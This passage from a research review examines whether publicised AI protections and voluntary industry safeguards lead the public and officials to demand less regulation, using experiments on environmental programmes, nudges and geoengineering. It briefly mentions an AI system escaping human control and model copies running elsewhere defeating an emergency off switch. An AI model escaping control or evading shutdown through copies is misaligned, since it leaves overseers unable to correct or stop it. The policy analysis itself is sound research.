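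Specialists also struggle to tell weak AI protections from strong ones, so laypeople can't defer to an expert consensus as they do about bridges. They might still sensibly doubt any defense against a much more capable opponent without understanding how the defense works, just as a beginner at chess can expect a grandmaster to win without being able to evaluate the position. But they couldn't tell which of two such defenses is better, and would probably judge by what they can see, such as an official name or a large budget.

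None of the studies here tested whether people can tell weak AI protections from strong ones. The researchers knew the right answers in their studies because they had set the odds or knew which headlines were false. Without a known right answer for defenses against a superhuman AI, nobody can measure how far the public overrates them.

### Which measures people are most likely to overrate

People are most likely to overestimate a protection when its name suggests more than it delivers and its gaps leave no visible sign. AI labels fit this description well. So would a "safety-tested" mark on a model, if the tests covered only a few dangers and the public assumed they covered them all. The announcement of an outside audit could mislead people in the same way, particularly if they trust the auditor and never learn what the company asked it to check. An emergency off switch probably could too,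 because people understand what a switch does but few think about copies of the model running elsewhere.

People are less likely to overrate a bank's defenses against cloned voices, because customers who lose money will complain. They are also less likely to overrate a bare promise from a company they already distrust. Sponsors could reduce the risk that people overrate other measures by saying what they haven't checked, just as the "TRUE" stamps made clear that unstamped headlines were merely unchecked.

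The second premise is therefore plausible for many measures that governments and companies are likely to advertise. But people can overestimate what a label covers and still worry, and the measured effects of partial AI labels are small.

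## Whether companies' voluntary safeguards reduce support for regulation

Overrating a protection weakens oversight only if people then ask for less oversight. The closest tests of this third premise come mostly from environmental policy, where researchers have told people about companies' voluntary efforts and then asked whether they still want a law. One large set of experiments found that voluntary programs substantially reduced support for regulation, while other work found small effects, no effect, or an increase. None of these experiments concerns AI.

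### Six strict rules and what companies offered instead

The best evidence for crowding out comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), in which Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether companies can prevent a strict law by adopting a modest program of their own. They chose six environmental issues and a strict rule that the government might adopt on each. They also wrote weak and strong versions of a voluntary program (which they called "shallow" and "deep"), based on existing law and company practice.

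| Proposed rule | Weak program | Strong program |
|---|---|---|
| Ban sales of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the waters where the tuna live | No fishing in 40% |
| Require new cars to get 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | Every new car gets at least 40 | Every new car gets at least 50 |
| Ban genetically modified food | Label it from 2020 | Label it from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoids, insecticides that may kill bees | Free training for farmers in safe use | Training, and no sales to farmers whose crops attract bees |
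| Ban plastic containers for packaged food and drinks | At least 30% recycled plastic | At least 70% recycled plastic |
| Ban wind turbines where birds might be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

Participants first read a short case for and against a rule and said whether they supported it. For tuna, they read that stocks were very low but that a ban would put many people in fishing and restaurants out of work. They then answered again in two imagined situations, first one where every company in the industry had adopted the voluntary program, and then one where only half had adopted it and the rest had done nothing. Half of the participants considered these two situations in the opposite order. On each issue, a person read about either the weak program or the strong one. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

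Three groups answered these questions. The sample of the general public was 1,708 American adults, surveyed in April 2014. The activists were 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition asking Congress to act on climate change. The officials were 923 people who worked in American government in 2015, three-quarters of them at the local level. Only 16 percent of the petition signers and 9 percent of the officials who received an invitation completed the survey, so these respondents may not be typical.

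### How far support fell

The table shows the average fall in support among activists and officials, in points on the 100-point scale. It includes only the first program each person considered on each issue, before they could compare it with another.

| Group | All companies, strong program | All companies, weak program | Half of companies, strong program | Half of companies, weak program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
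| Audubon affiliates | 20 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Petition signers | 20 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Officials | 12 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Industry-wide programs reduced support for regulation even among people who had actively demanded environmental laws. The number of companies taking part mattered much more than what they did. A weak program that every company joined reduced support at least twice as much as a strong program that only half of them joined.

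This is odd, because on some of the issues the two programs would achieve about the same. Keeping half of the tuna fleet out of 40 percent of the waters removes about as much fishing as keeping the whole fleet out of 20 percent. A 60 percent cut in bird deaths at half of the wind farms saves slightly more birds than a 25 percent cut at all of them, assuming the farms are similar. Participants may have reasoned that the companies outside the program would catch the fish that the others left, or that an industry that is only partly committed needs a law to make the rules fair. But the pattern also resembles the Swiss airport experiment, in which people preferred a quick search of everyone to a thorough search of a few that caught just as much.

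In 2016, Malhotra and colleagues surveyed another 608 officials and varied how many companies took part. The results again count only the first program that each official considered. Support fell by 4 points when half of the companies joined, 2 points at 55 percent, 4 points at 75 percent, 8 points at 95 percent and 14 points when all of them did. Going from 95 to 100 percent participation therefore reduced support by 6 points, as much as going from 55 to 95 percent.

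In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they saw the effect only when nearly all companies joined, but in the published abstract they wrote that it was strongest when all did. The later wording fits the results better, since the Audubon affiliates also reacted a little when half of the companies joined.

Activists distinguished weak programs from strong ones, but the general public did not. When the whole industry joined, a strong program reduced support by about 5 points more than a weak one among Audubon affiliates and 8 points more among petition signers. In 2018, the researchers ran two more experiments, one on neonicotinoids and one on tuna, each with about 2,000 American adults. In both, voluntary programs substantially reduced support for a ban, and industry-wide programs reduced it most, but people reacted to weak and strong programs alike. The activists presumably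 knew more about these issues or read the details more carefully.

In an article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective." Greenwashing means making a company look better for the environment than it is. The article also reports simulations in which supporters of regulation won in 68 percent of cases without any voluntary program, 16 percent with a weak industry-wide program and 4 percent with a strong one. These drops come from a model rather than real legislation. They are much larger than the changes in average support, presumably because a shift of several points can decide which side wins a close contest.

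### What counted as a weak program

Some of the weak programs would have done a lot of good. Only 2 to 3 percent of the world's oceans were then protected from tuna fishing, so a promise to stay out of 20 percent of the tuna's waters would have been a big improvement, as Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge. Other weak programs would have added almost nothing. Existing rules already required new cars and light trucks to average 38 or 39 miles per gallon by 2020, and insecticide labels already explained how to avoid harming bees. People who read about the weak tuna program weren't told how much protection already existed or that a stronger program was possible. The public may therefore have failed to distinguish weak programs from strong ones partly because it lacked information.

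It can also be reasonable to want a law less once companies have solved part of the problem. Over 10,000 miles, a rule that raises a car from 40 to 60 miles per gallon saves about 83 gallons of fuel. If the car already gets 50 miles per gallon, the same rule saves only about 33 gallons. A person who wants regulation less in the second case is not falsely reassured, because the rule would achieve less. The fall in support is evidence that voluntary programs crowd out regulation, but only part of that fall can be a mistake. The clearest sign of a mistake is that the public reacts equally to weak and strong programs, even though a strong program leaves much less for the law to do.

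The wording also made the programs sound more reliable than real promises, because participants had to suppose that companies would take the steps described. People who read about a voluntary commitment in the news can doubt that companies will keep it.

The researchers may also have suggested to people that they should change their answer by asking the same question before and after describing a program. To test this, the researchers in the 2018 experiments asked some participants only once. Among these participants, those who had read about a program supported a ban less than those who had not, and the difference was about as large as when people answered twice. This largely rules out repeated questioning as the explanation, but the artificial nature of the question could still have affected the results.

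### Companies whose pledges did not reduce support

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found nearly the opposite. Their two studies examined support for laws that would require everyone to do what some companies had already decided to do, such as practice sustainable forestry or sell cage-free eggs. They found that a company's announcement can increase support for such a law, though the effect differs with people's politics. A later paper by other researchers, apparently referring to this work, describes the increase as moderate and occurring particularly among conservatives. People wary of regulation may take a large company's decision as a sign that the practice is affordable. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could mention corporate endorsements when explaining a proposed law to the public.

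That later paper, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* by Kim, Macey and Underhill, tested the question with real companies and real proposals. ESG (environmental, social and governance) is a common label for companies' efforts to look after more than profit. The researchers ran two randomized experiments with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the American population. They registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

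Their first experiment concerned Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste, which only some participants read about. Separately, some participants read that Coca-Cola supported a bottle bill, some read that it opposed one, and some read nothing about its position. A bottle bill makes buyers pay a small deposit that they get back when they return the bottle. Both descriptions of the company's position were true, because it has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others.

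The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for bottle bills. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but people who had read about them were no more likely to follow the company's position on the law.

The researchers designed the second experiment to make a large effect as likely as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have firm opinions about them and Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on that subject. They used publicity material from Walmart and added the support of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, to make the company's efforts more believable. They also gave every participant arguments against regulation, so that opposing it would feel acceptable.

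Even so, support for regulation was about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who had read about Walmart's efforts than among those who hadn't, a difference of about one-seventh of a standard deviation. Among those who read about the efforts, support rose about 5 points from before reading to after. The question covered three kinds of rules: a ban on use in lawns and gardens, a complete ban, and mandatory labels. Kim and colleagues consider the increase too small to matter in practice.

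They also repeated the earlier experiment's test of an industry-wide program, with much weaker results. In the full sample, the program had no detectable effect on support. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This result seriously weakens the claim that industry-wide programs reduce public support for regulation, because the replication used the issue on which the effect should have been easiest to find. Both studies had large samples, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why their results differ. However, the replication involved only the general public, so it provides no evidence against the results for activists and officials.

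### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Kim and colleagues think that voluntary efforts have two opposing effects on support for regulation. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that somebody was already fixing the problem, and people who thought so supported regulation less. But those who read about the efforts were also more likely to think that Walmart wouldn't fight the new rules, which made regulation seem more feasible, and people who thought it was more feasible supported it more.

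Suppose, with invented numbers, that when Walmart alone acts, support for regulation rises 6 points because people think regulation is feasible and falls 3 points because they think the problem is being handled, for a net gain of 3 points. If every retailer acted, the problem would seem much closer to being solved, and that belief might lower support by 14 points. Support would then fall by 8 points overall, unless regulation also seemed much more feasible. The same two beliefs could therefore raise support (crowding in) when one company acts and lower it (crowding out) when the whole industry does.

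This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers randomly chose who read about Walmart, so they can be fairly confident that the material changed people's beliefs. But they did not randomly assign the belief that the problem was under control, so people who held this belief may have supported regulation less for some other reason, such as a general trust in business.

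Other researchers have mostly concentrated on reasons for crowding out. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, uses a model that can be written as

R = R(P(L), M(L))

where R is public demand for more regulation and L is how much companies seem to be doing voluntarily. P is how much good people think more regulation would do, and M is how costly they think it would be for companies to do still more. As L rises, P falls, because less of the problem remains. M rises, because companies have already taken the cheap steps. Demand for regulation increases with P and decreases with M, so both changes reduce it.

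The model can only predict crowding out. To account for what Kim and colleagues found, it would need a third term for how feasible regulation seems, which rises with L and increases demand. Raising L could then either increase or reduce demand overall. In this extended model, companies could also increase crowding out by adopting voluntary safeguards while loudly opposing any law, because the problem may then seem under control without regulation seeming any more feasible.

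### Accusing companies of greenwashing

If voluntary efforts reduce support for regulation because people overrate them, criticism of those efforts should bring support back. Kolcava tested this with a representative sample of 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. One group read about companies' voluntary efforts, either shops reducing plastic packaging or car importers selling more electric cars. A second group read the same text followed by an imitation magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing. A third group read a neutral text about how the Swiss parliament works.

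In the version about shops, the shops planned to replace much of their plastic with materials such as paper. According to the critical article, paper packaging is no better for the environment, because making it takes more water, energy and chemicals, and the shops would have to sell fewer ready-made salads and sandwiches to make a real difference.

People who read the accusation rated the companies' efforts 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale, or about 0.41 standard deviations, than people who read the neutral text. But their support for regulation hardly changed. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for making companies report on their efforts, or for laws to cut disposable products or gasoline and diesel cars. The closest thing to an effect was that support for mandatory reports was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only about the companies'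 efforts, and this could be chance.

This result weakens the third premise, because people changed their minds about how well a protection worked without changing how much regulation they wanted. But the experiment is a limited test of whether criticism can undo crowding out. The companies' efforts had not reduced average support by much, so there was little lost support for the accusation to restore. Support for laws against disposable products was also already high, which left less room for it to rise.

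The average effect was small, but reactions differed by politics and environmental concern. People on the left and people who cared strongly about the environment supported regulation less after reading about the companies' efforts. Those on the right and those less concerned about the environment supported it slightly more, though this increase could be chance. Their support rose further after they read the accusation. Kolcava calls these comparisons exploratory. They are consistent with Dana and Nadler's finding that reactions depend on politics, and with Malhotra and colleagues' finding that activists react strongly. If these differences are real, a voluntary safeguard might mainly reduce support among the people who were asking for regulation, while leaving overall support almost unchanged.

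Some evidence of crowding out also comes from Switzerland. NRP 73's page on a completed Swiss research project, *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, lists an article by Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer titled "Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad". People may find it easier to leave a problem to companies when the harm happens in another country.

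### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious difference between the studies is how much of the industry takes part. Malhotra and colleagues found large effects when every company joined and small ones when half did. Dana and Nadler studied announcements by particular companies, and Kim and colleagues' main experiments concerned one company each. These results are compatible, since people don't expect Coca-Cola to solve plastic waste alone. But participation can't fully explain the difference in results, because Kim and colleagues found almost no crowding out even when they asked about the whole industry.

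The proposed laws also differed. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make every company do what some were already doing. A company that has stopped selling eggs from caged hens has shown that a law against the cages is practical, and it may want its competitors to bear the same costs. Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about bans that went much further than the voluntary programs. A company that trains farmers to use an insecticide carefully hasn't shown whether they can do without it. Voluntary efforts may therefore increase support for a law that copies them and reduce support for a much stricter one. The Walmart results don't fully fit this explanation, since the researchers asked about rules that included a complete ban.

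People with firm opinions should also be less likely to change them. Kim and colleagues and Kolcava both studied plastic waste, which most people have heard about many times. Many participants probably also knew, or assumed, that companies were doing something about it. If so, any crowding out had already happened before the experiment began, and reading about the efforts again would change little. A result of zero would then show only that one more announcement has no effect, not that people would want the same regulation if companies did nothing.

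The smaller estimates also come from more realistic conditions. Kim and colleagues used material that companies really publish, while Malhotra and colleagues asked people to imagine that a whole industry had agreed. Such agreement is rare. According to Dana and Nadler, private certification covers only about 7 percent of the world's fisheries. But industry-wide agreement could be realistic in an industry less fragmented than tuna, where a few large companies make up most of the market.

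An ordinary corporate pledge most likely changes the general public's support for regulation by a few points in either direction. An industry-wide program might reduce support by more, but the failed replication makes this uncertain. The evidence of crowding out is better for activists and officials, because it appeared in two separate groups of activists, with large effects, and in two samples of officials.

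### What to expect from an accord on AI

The White House accord is closer to an industry-wide program than Walmart's efforts were, because most of the leading American developers signed it. The evidence from tuna and cars suggests that this makes crowding out more likely. But Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer did not sign. If officials judged AI as they judged the environmental issues, believing that the accord covered 95 percent of the industry might reduce support for strict rules by about 8 points, while believing that it covered three-quarters might reduce support by only about 4. A headline saying that "AI companies" have agreed to safety controls could therefore reduce support more than one saying that six of them have.

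Partial participation may also achieve less for AI than for tuna. Some fish survive if half of the fleet stops fishing in an area, but the precautions of all other AI developers may not help much if a single developer builds a system that escapes human control. Someone who thought about this would find a partial AI accord less reassuring than a partial fishing agreement, though the studies of privacy policies and AI labels suggest that many people won't think about it.

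The effect may also depend on which law a pollster asks about. The accord could increase support for compulsory outside audits, by analogy with the laws that Dana and Nadler studied, because its signers have conceded that such audits are practical. Licensing developers or limiting how capable their systems may become would go much further, so the accord could reduce support for those rules, by analogy with the bans. A poll question about only "regulating AI" could miss both changes if they canceled out.

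Whether the accord makes regulation seem more feasible depends partly on what its signers do next. If they ask Congress to write its terms into law, people may conclude that the companies won't resist regulation, as participants concluded about Walmart. If they present the accord as a reason not to regulate them, it may only create the impression that the problem is under control. The Coca-Cola experiment suggests that the accord won't make people much more likely to adopt the companies' views on particular bills, even if it improves the companies' image.

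Participants in the fishing and car experiments imagined that companies were actually taking the steps, while the accord is so far mostly a set of promises. The accord might therefore reduce support for regulation more once the companies have hired auditors and can show what they have done. Thorough audits would justify some of that drop, but support may fall about as much if the audits are superficial.

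These predictions all apply findings about the environment to AI, and people may think differently about technology companies. The closest evidence is a survey in eight countries, not an experiment. Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports that most people would rather have companies than governments responsible for rules about online content, though they also want the companies to do more against false information. The question covered generative AI tools as well as social networks. Voluntary safeguards therefore have less support for government rules to reduce in this area. But rules about online content raise fears of censorship, which rules on testing dangerous AI systems mostly don't, so the public may be much less willing to leave testing rules to the companies.

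## Whether cheap or partial fixes reduce support for costly policies

Governments, like companies, can offer a weak measure when a strong one would cost too much, and engineers can offer technical fixes that limit the damage from a problem without addressing its cause. Researchers have tested whether such measures weaken support for cutting emissions. Offering people a cheap climate policy substantially reduced their support for a carbon tax, while telling them about technical protections hardly changed their support for cutting emissions. None of these experiments concerns AI, but protection against a warmer climate is closer to societal hardening than a company's pledge is.

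### A green default and a carbon tax

A carbon tax raises the price of fuel and electricity according to how much carbon dioxide they produce. It reduces emissions, but voters notice the cost. A government could instead require power companies to put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opt out. This green default is a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or making it more expensive. It costs almost nothing, but it achieves much less than the tax would because home electricity causes only a small part of emissions.

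Advocates of nudges usually describe them as additions to taxes and laws. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall looking for evidence on whether the public sees nudges as replacements, and finding none despite a decade of debate. They then ran six experiments, which they published in 2019.

In the first study, 201 Americans read about the green default and a tax of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, and imagined that they were policymakers. Half of them could either adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70 percent adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55 percent adopted the tax, alone or with the default. Nobody had to give up the tax to get the default, so having the default available must have led some people to decide that the tax was no longer worth having.

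The table shows the main comparisons involving the carbon tax. In the last three rows, "without" means people decided on the tax before hearing about the default, and "with" means they decided on the default first.

| Comparison | Support for the tax without the default | Support with the default |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with more people | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing what the tax would cost households | 46% | 38% |
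| Same wording, new participants | 45% | 26% |
| Same wording, with a pension default instead | 44% | 44% |
| Changed order of questions | 61% | 43% |
| Changed order, policy school alumni | 76% | 59% |
| Changed order, final experiment | 70% | 60% |

The green default evidently reduced support for the tax because people thought it dealt with the same problem. Support might instead have fallen because participants had four options rather than two, or because they disliked adopting two policies at once. To test this, the researchers gave some participants four options that included a policy unrelated to climate, which enrolled workers in a pension plan by default. Support for the tax didn't fall among these participants.

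Considering the cheap default first reduced support for the expensive tax, but considering the tax first did not reduce support for the default. About 87 percent supported the default when they had already considered the tax, and 84 percent when they had not. This is evidence against the idea that approving any one policy makes people feel they have done enough, because approving the tax first should then have lowered support for the default. Considering a pension default first also reduced support for expanding Social Security, from 59 to 41 percent.

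The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The three smallest drops in the table, of 8 to 10 points, could each be due to chance. Two of the experiments used the same description of the tax and the same green default, yet support fell by 8 points in one and 19 in the other. Differences like that are expected with about 200 people in each group, and the average of the two, about 13 points, is a better guess than either. Across all the climate experiments, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which is larger than most of the effects that precautions against phone radiation had on perceived risk.

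Expertise made little difference. The alumni in the table had studied at Carnegie Mellon University's public policy school, and more than half of the 641 participants had worked on public policy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Green Energy Nudges Come With a Hidden Cost* (2019) reports that most of those with policy expertise wrongly thought the default would cut emissions more than the tax. Only about 14 percent of the alumni the researchers contacted completed the survey, so the rest may have judged the policies more accurately. Still, the result agrees with the evidence that voluntary corporate programs reduce support for regulation among officials as well as the public.

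### What happened when people learned that the default was weak

The final experiment tested whether telling people how little the default would do restores support for the tax. One group considered the default first, as before, and 60 percent of them then supported the tax. Another group also learned that such defaults move only some households to green energy and that household electricity is a minor source of emissions. In that group, 72 percent supported the tax, slightly more than among people who had decided on the tax before hearing of the default.

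This information lowered the default's average effectiveness rating from 3.1 to 2.4 on a five-point scale, but 79 percent of people who received it still wanted to adopt the default, compared with 82 percent of those who hadn't. Evidently, people can accept that a cheap measure is weak and still support both it and the stronger one. This is encouraging for anyone who wants both hardening and oversight.

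Explaining instead that a government could use carbon tax revenue to lower other taxes worked about as well, with 73 percent supporting the tax. So the default may have reduced support partly because people overrated it and partly because it let them avoid an unpleasant bill. Even people who knew that the tax would achieve more supported it less when the default was available, which suggests that overrating the default was only part of the reason.

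The remedy may work less well outside an experiment. The participants learned how weak the default was just before they decided, from researchers who had no reason to mislead them, and nobody argued the other side. In politics, people usually hear about a weak measure first from its sponsor. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* points out that policymakers who want to avoid more expensive policies have a motive to exaggerate what nudges can do. The accusation of greenwashing in Kolcava's study hardly changed support for regulation, though the companies' efforts had not reduced that support much in the first place.

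### Later research on cheap measures

Hagmann, Liao and colleagues propose in *Costly Distractions* that limited attention causes crowding out. Taxes and mandates can work well alongside efforts to change individual behavior, but people and policymakers can think about only so much at once, so a campaign about one distracts them from the other. If this is right, a weak measure could reduce demand for oversight even among people who know it is weak, because discussing it would take up their attention.

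Other researchers have found similar effects with different measures. Exaly, an index of academic citations, lists a 2021 paper whose title reports that incentives for household recycling crowd out support for other waste policies. It also lists a 2022 paper which found that encouraging people to save energy themselves crowded out support for national climate policy. But when researchers in Australia and Iran showed people varying numbers of individual climate solutions, this did not reduce support for systemic ones. None of these studies exactly repeated the carbon tax experiments, so they can't establish how large the effect in those experiments is.

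Cass Sunstein, who helped popularize nudges, writes that there is "no empirical support" for the idea that measures to help individuals make systemic reform less likely (Sunstein 2023). This is too strong if it refers to public opinion, since six experiments had already found crowding out. It is more defensible if it refers to reform itself, because the experiments involved hypothetical decisions and no legislature. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, takes a middle position and looks for measures that would complement climate policy instead of undermining it.

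### Learning that someone might dim the sun

Societal hardening is more like solar geoengineering than a green default, because it acts on consequences, whereas a green default acts weakly on the cause of climate change. Solar geoengineering refers to proposed techniques for cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. It would leave the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic.

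Critics worry that people who hear of a climate fix such as geoengineering will lose interest in cutting emissions. They often call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where policyholders may take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. In one version of the argument, a government that researches geoengineering is like an insurer, and the public is like a homeowner who stops checking the smoke alarm.

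*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested this on 2,284 Americans. One group read about climate change and solar geoengineering, another about climate change and ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to disguise the study's purpose. Participants could then give up to 30 pence of their earnings to a charity and click on links to real petitions. They were also asked whether they supported a carbon tax and planned to reduce their own emissions.

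Reading about geoengineering made little difference to donations, petition clicks or support for a carbon tax. About 15 percent of each group gave money to a climate charity, and about 16 percent clicked on a climate petition. Average support for a carbon tax was 3.71 on a five-point scale among people who had read about geoengineering and 3.80 among those who had read about racism, a difference that could be due to chance.

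An experiment may show no effect because it was too small to detect one, so the researchers also calculated how large an effect their results could rule out. For the carbon tax, they could rule out a change of more than 0.21 points in either direction, equivalent to about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment is good evidence against a drop as large as most of those in the green default experiments, but it could have missed a drop of 2 or 3 points on that scale.

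People who read about ordinary ways to cut emissions said they were somewhat more likely to reduce their own (3.45 on a five-point scale) than people who read about geoengineering (3.25) or racism (3.29). If this difference is real, reading about geoengineering did not discourage people from cutting emissions, but it took the place of a message that could have encouraged them. That would fit the idea that policies compete for attention. But the advantage over the text about racism did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes.

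Studies other than surveys have found similar results. In a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people, Merk and Wagner (2023) found that messages about geoengineering mostly made no difference to people's willingness to support a large American environmental organization, compared with ordinary climate messages. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* reports an experiment in which groups of people faced a shared climate risk, and it also found no evidence of moral hazard.

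In a game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe, players acting as citizens did not become complacent when geoengineering was possible, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. Officials with the same mistaken belief might hold back a useful protection to keep the public worried. Warning that AI hardening will make people complacent could likewise discourage hardening that works.

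### When the fix itself is alarming

Some researchers have found that news of geoengineering increases support for cutting emissions, an effect called crowding in. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) told some Americans about geoengineering before asking how they would vote on a national carbon tax. Those people were more likely to support the tax than those who weren't told. The likely reason is that they were alarmed to learn that serious scientists were considering spraying acid into the sky, and concluded that climate change must be worse than they had thought.

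*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) looked for both effects among 2,509 Americans. The researchers assigned people to read a balanced text on geoengineering, a text on the importance of cutting emissions, both texts or neither. Everyone then rated eight climate policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel standards and an international treaty.

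The text on geoengineering clearly alarmed people. Those who read it were more likely to think that failing to cut emissions now would force people to use harmful, unproven technologies later (by 0.195 standard deviations). They were also less likely to think that technology could solve global warming without large cuts in emissions (by 0.144). But support for the eight policies hardly changed. Even people who read both texts scored only 0.053 standard deviations higher than people who read neither, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, researchers studying an AI safeguard could find that it clearly alarms people and still see no change in demand for oversight.

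Antoan and colleagues also doubt some earlier findings of crowding in. They point out that the analysis by Cherry and colleagues adjusted for answers people gave after reading about geoengineering. If the text had changed those answers, the adjustment could have introduced differences between the two groups that random assignment was supposed to prevent. The two studies also differ on who reacts. In the earlier one, the increase came from people with egalitarian and community-minded views, many of whom are probably liberals. In the later one, liberals if anything became slightly less supportive, and the most favorable reaction came from people who had not been very concerned about climate change. Neither pattern is reliable enough to support conclusions about which groups react.

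The description of the fix seems to matter more than who reads it. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes an experiment in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions when the text called it a "great solution" that left little else to do. A neutral text presenting it as a risky addition to emissions cuts did not. Merk and Wagner likewise found effects only with extreme messengers and framings. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024) that exaggerated descriptions can produce moral hazard "or its inverse", but sensible ones produce neither.

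That is less reassuring for AI, because researchers can write a balanced text, but a minister opening a new cyber defense center probably won't say which attacks it can't stop.

### Helping farmers live with a warmer climate

Most hardening is more like adaptation to climate change, such as building flood defenses or planting drought-resistant crops, than like solar geoengineering, which is strange and frightening. Researchers use "risk compensation" for the possibility that adaptation makes people feel safe enough to neglect cutting emissions, and "risk salience" for the possibility that it reminds them of the danger. These correspond closely to the reassurance and alarm effects.

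*Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers, 369 of whom gave the answers needed for the main result. Some watched a 90-second video about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. The video explained that farms are vulnerable to climate change and that cover crops would make the viewer's own farm more resilient. Others watched a video that presented cover crops as a way to reduce emissions, and the rest watched no video. All then said whether they supported a national agreement to cut emissions from farming.

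Support was 54 percent among farmers who had watched no video, 66 percent after the video about emissions and 75 percent after the video about resilience. The researchers conclude that farmers don't see adaptation as a substitute for cutting emissions. Farmers who had watched the resilience video were also more concerned about local climate damage, which suggests that the video raised support by alarming them.

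The averages are less impressive than the 21-point rise. On the seven-point scale, the resilience group averaged 4.92 and the group without a video averaged 4.47, a gap of 0.45. The same groups had already differed by about 0.3 points before anyone watched a video (4.8 compared with 4.5). Chance can easily produce such a difference between groups of this size, but the earlier difference means that the video may account for only a small part of the later gap. The videos also made no difference to how many farmers later applied for a subsidy to plant cover crops, which was about 16 percent in every group.

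Older studies give similar and equally modest results. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) showed people a news article about an irrigation technology, described as either a protection against drought, a way to reduce emissions or an improvement in efficiency. Political moderates who read about drought gave climate change a higher priority than those who read the other versions, but a second experiment did not repeat the result. Neither experiment found evidence that talking about adaptation reduces support for cutting emissions. Byfuglien and colleagues also describe five experiments in four countries. In two of the experiments, thinking about adaptation first made people more favorable to cutting emissions.

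Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, point to another way that adaptation could increase support for emissions cuts. They told some of the 2,000 Americans in their study what adaptation would cost, on the theory that people who learn the cost of coping with a problem may prefer to prevent it. Byfuglien and colleagues count the study among those that favor risk salience. Hardening against AI also costs money, and taxpayers would pay much of it, while AI companies would pay most of the direct cost of oversight.

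### Why a choice of policies has a larger effect

In most of the carbon tax experiments, people could adopt the cheap measure, whereas in the geoengineering and adaptation experiments they learned about a protection but had no say over whether anyone used it.

In the experiment with the pension default, all participants read about one of the two defaults before deciding on the tax, but only half could adopt the default they had read about. Among those who could not, 45 percent of people who had read about the green default supported the tax, compared with 44 percent of people who had read about the pension default, so just knowing about the green default did not reduce support. Support fell to 26 percent only when people could adopt the green default.

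The small effects of hearing about geoengineering may be consistent with the large effects of the green default, because people who can choose an alternative may feel that they have dealt with the problem. Just hearing about an alternative leaves the problem unsolved, so people have no reason to drop the policy they wanted.

But hardening can also be a measure that a government has already adopted, rather than an idea or an option. The experiments that changed the order of the questions come closest to this case, because most people who considered the default first had just imagined adopting it when they reached the tax. Support for the tax was 9 to 18 points lower among people who considered the default first than among those who considered the tax first. The comparison is imperfect because people who have chosen a measure themselves may feel more satisfied with it than people who read that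 a distant agency has adopted it.

A protection that works will also reduce the need for other policies, and people may notice. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) presents an economic model in which geoengineering is in use and lowers temperatures. If it is certain to continue, the optimal carbon tax falls, emissions rise and the move to green energy slows, even though nobody in the model overestimates how well the protection works. Experiments in which people only read about geoengineering can't capture this effect, because the participants haven't seen it lower temperatures. If AI defenses visibly prevented attacks for several years, support for oversight might decline much more than it would after an announcement, and some of that decline would be reasonable.

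### Which kind of experiment AI hardening resembles

Announcements of AI hardening typically don't present it as an alternative to oversight. A government might promise to pay for better defenses at hospitals, for example, without mentioning rules for AI developers. The best evidence on how such announcements affect support for oversight comes from the experiments on adaptation. For protections against extreme and unfamiliar dangers, the geoengineering experiments are the second-best guide. Together they suggest that average support for oversight would change by a few points at most, and could as easily rise as fall.

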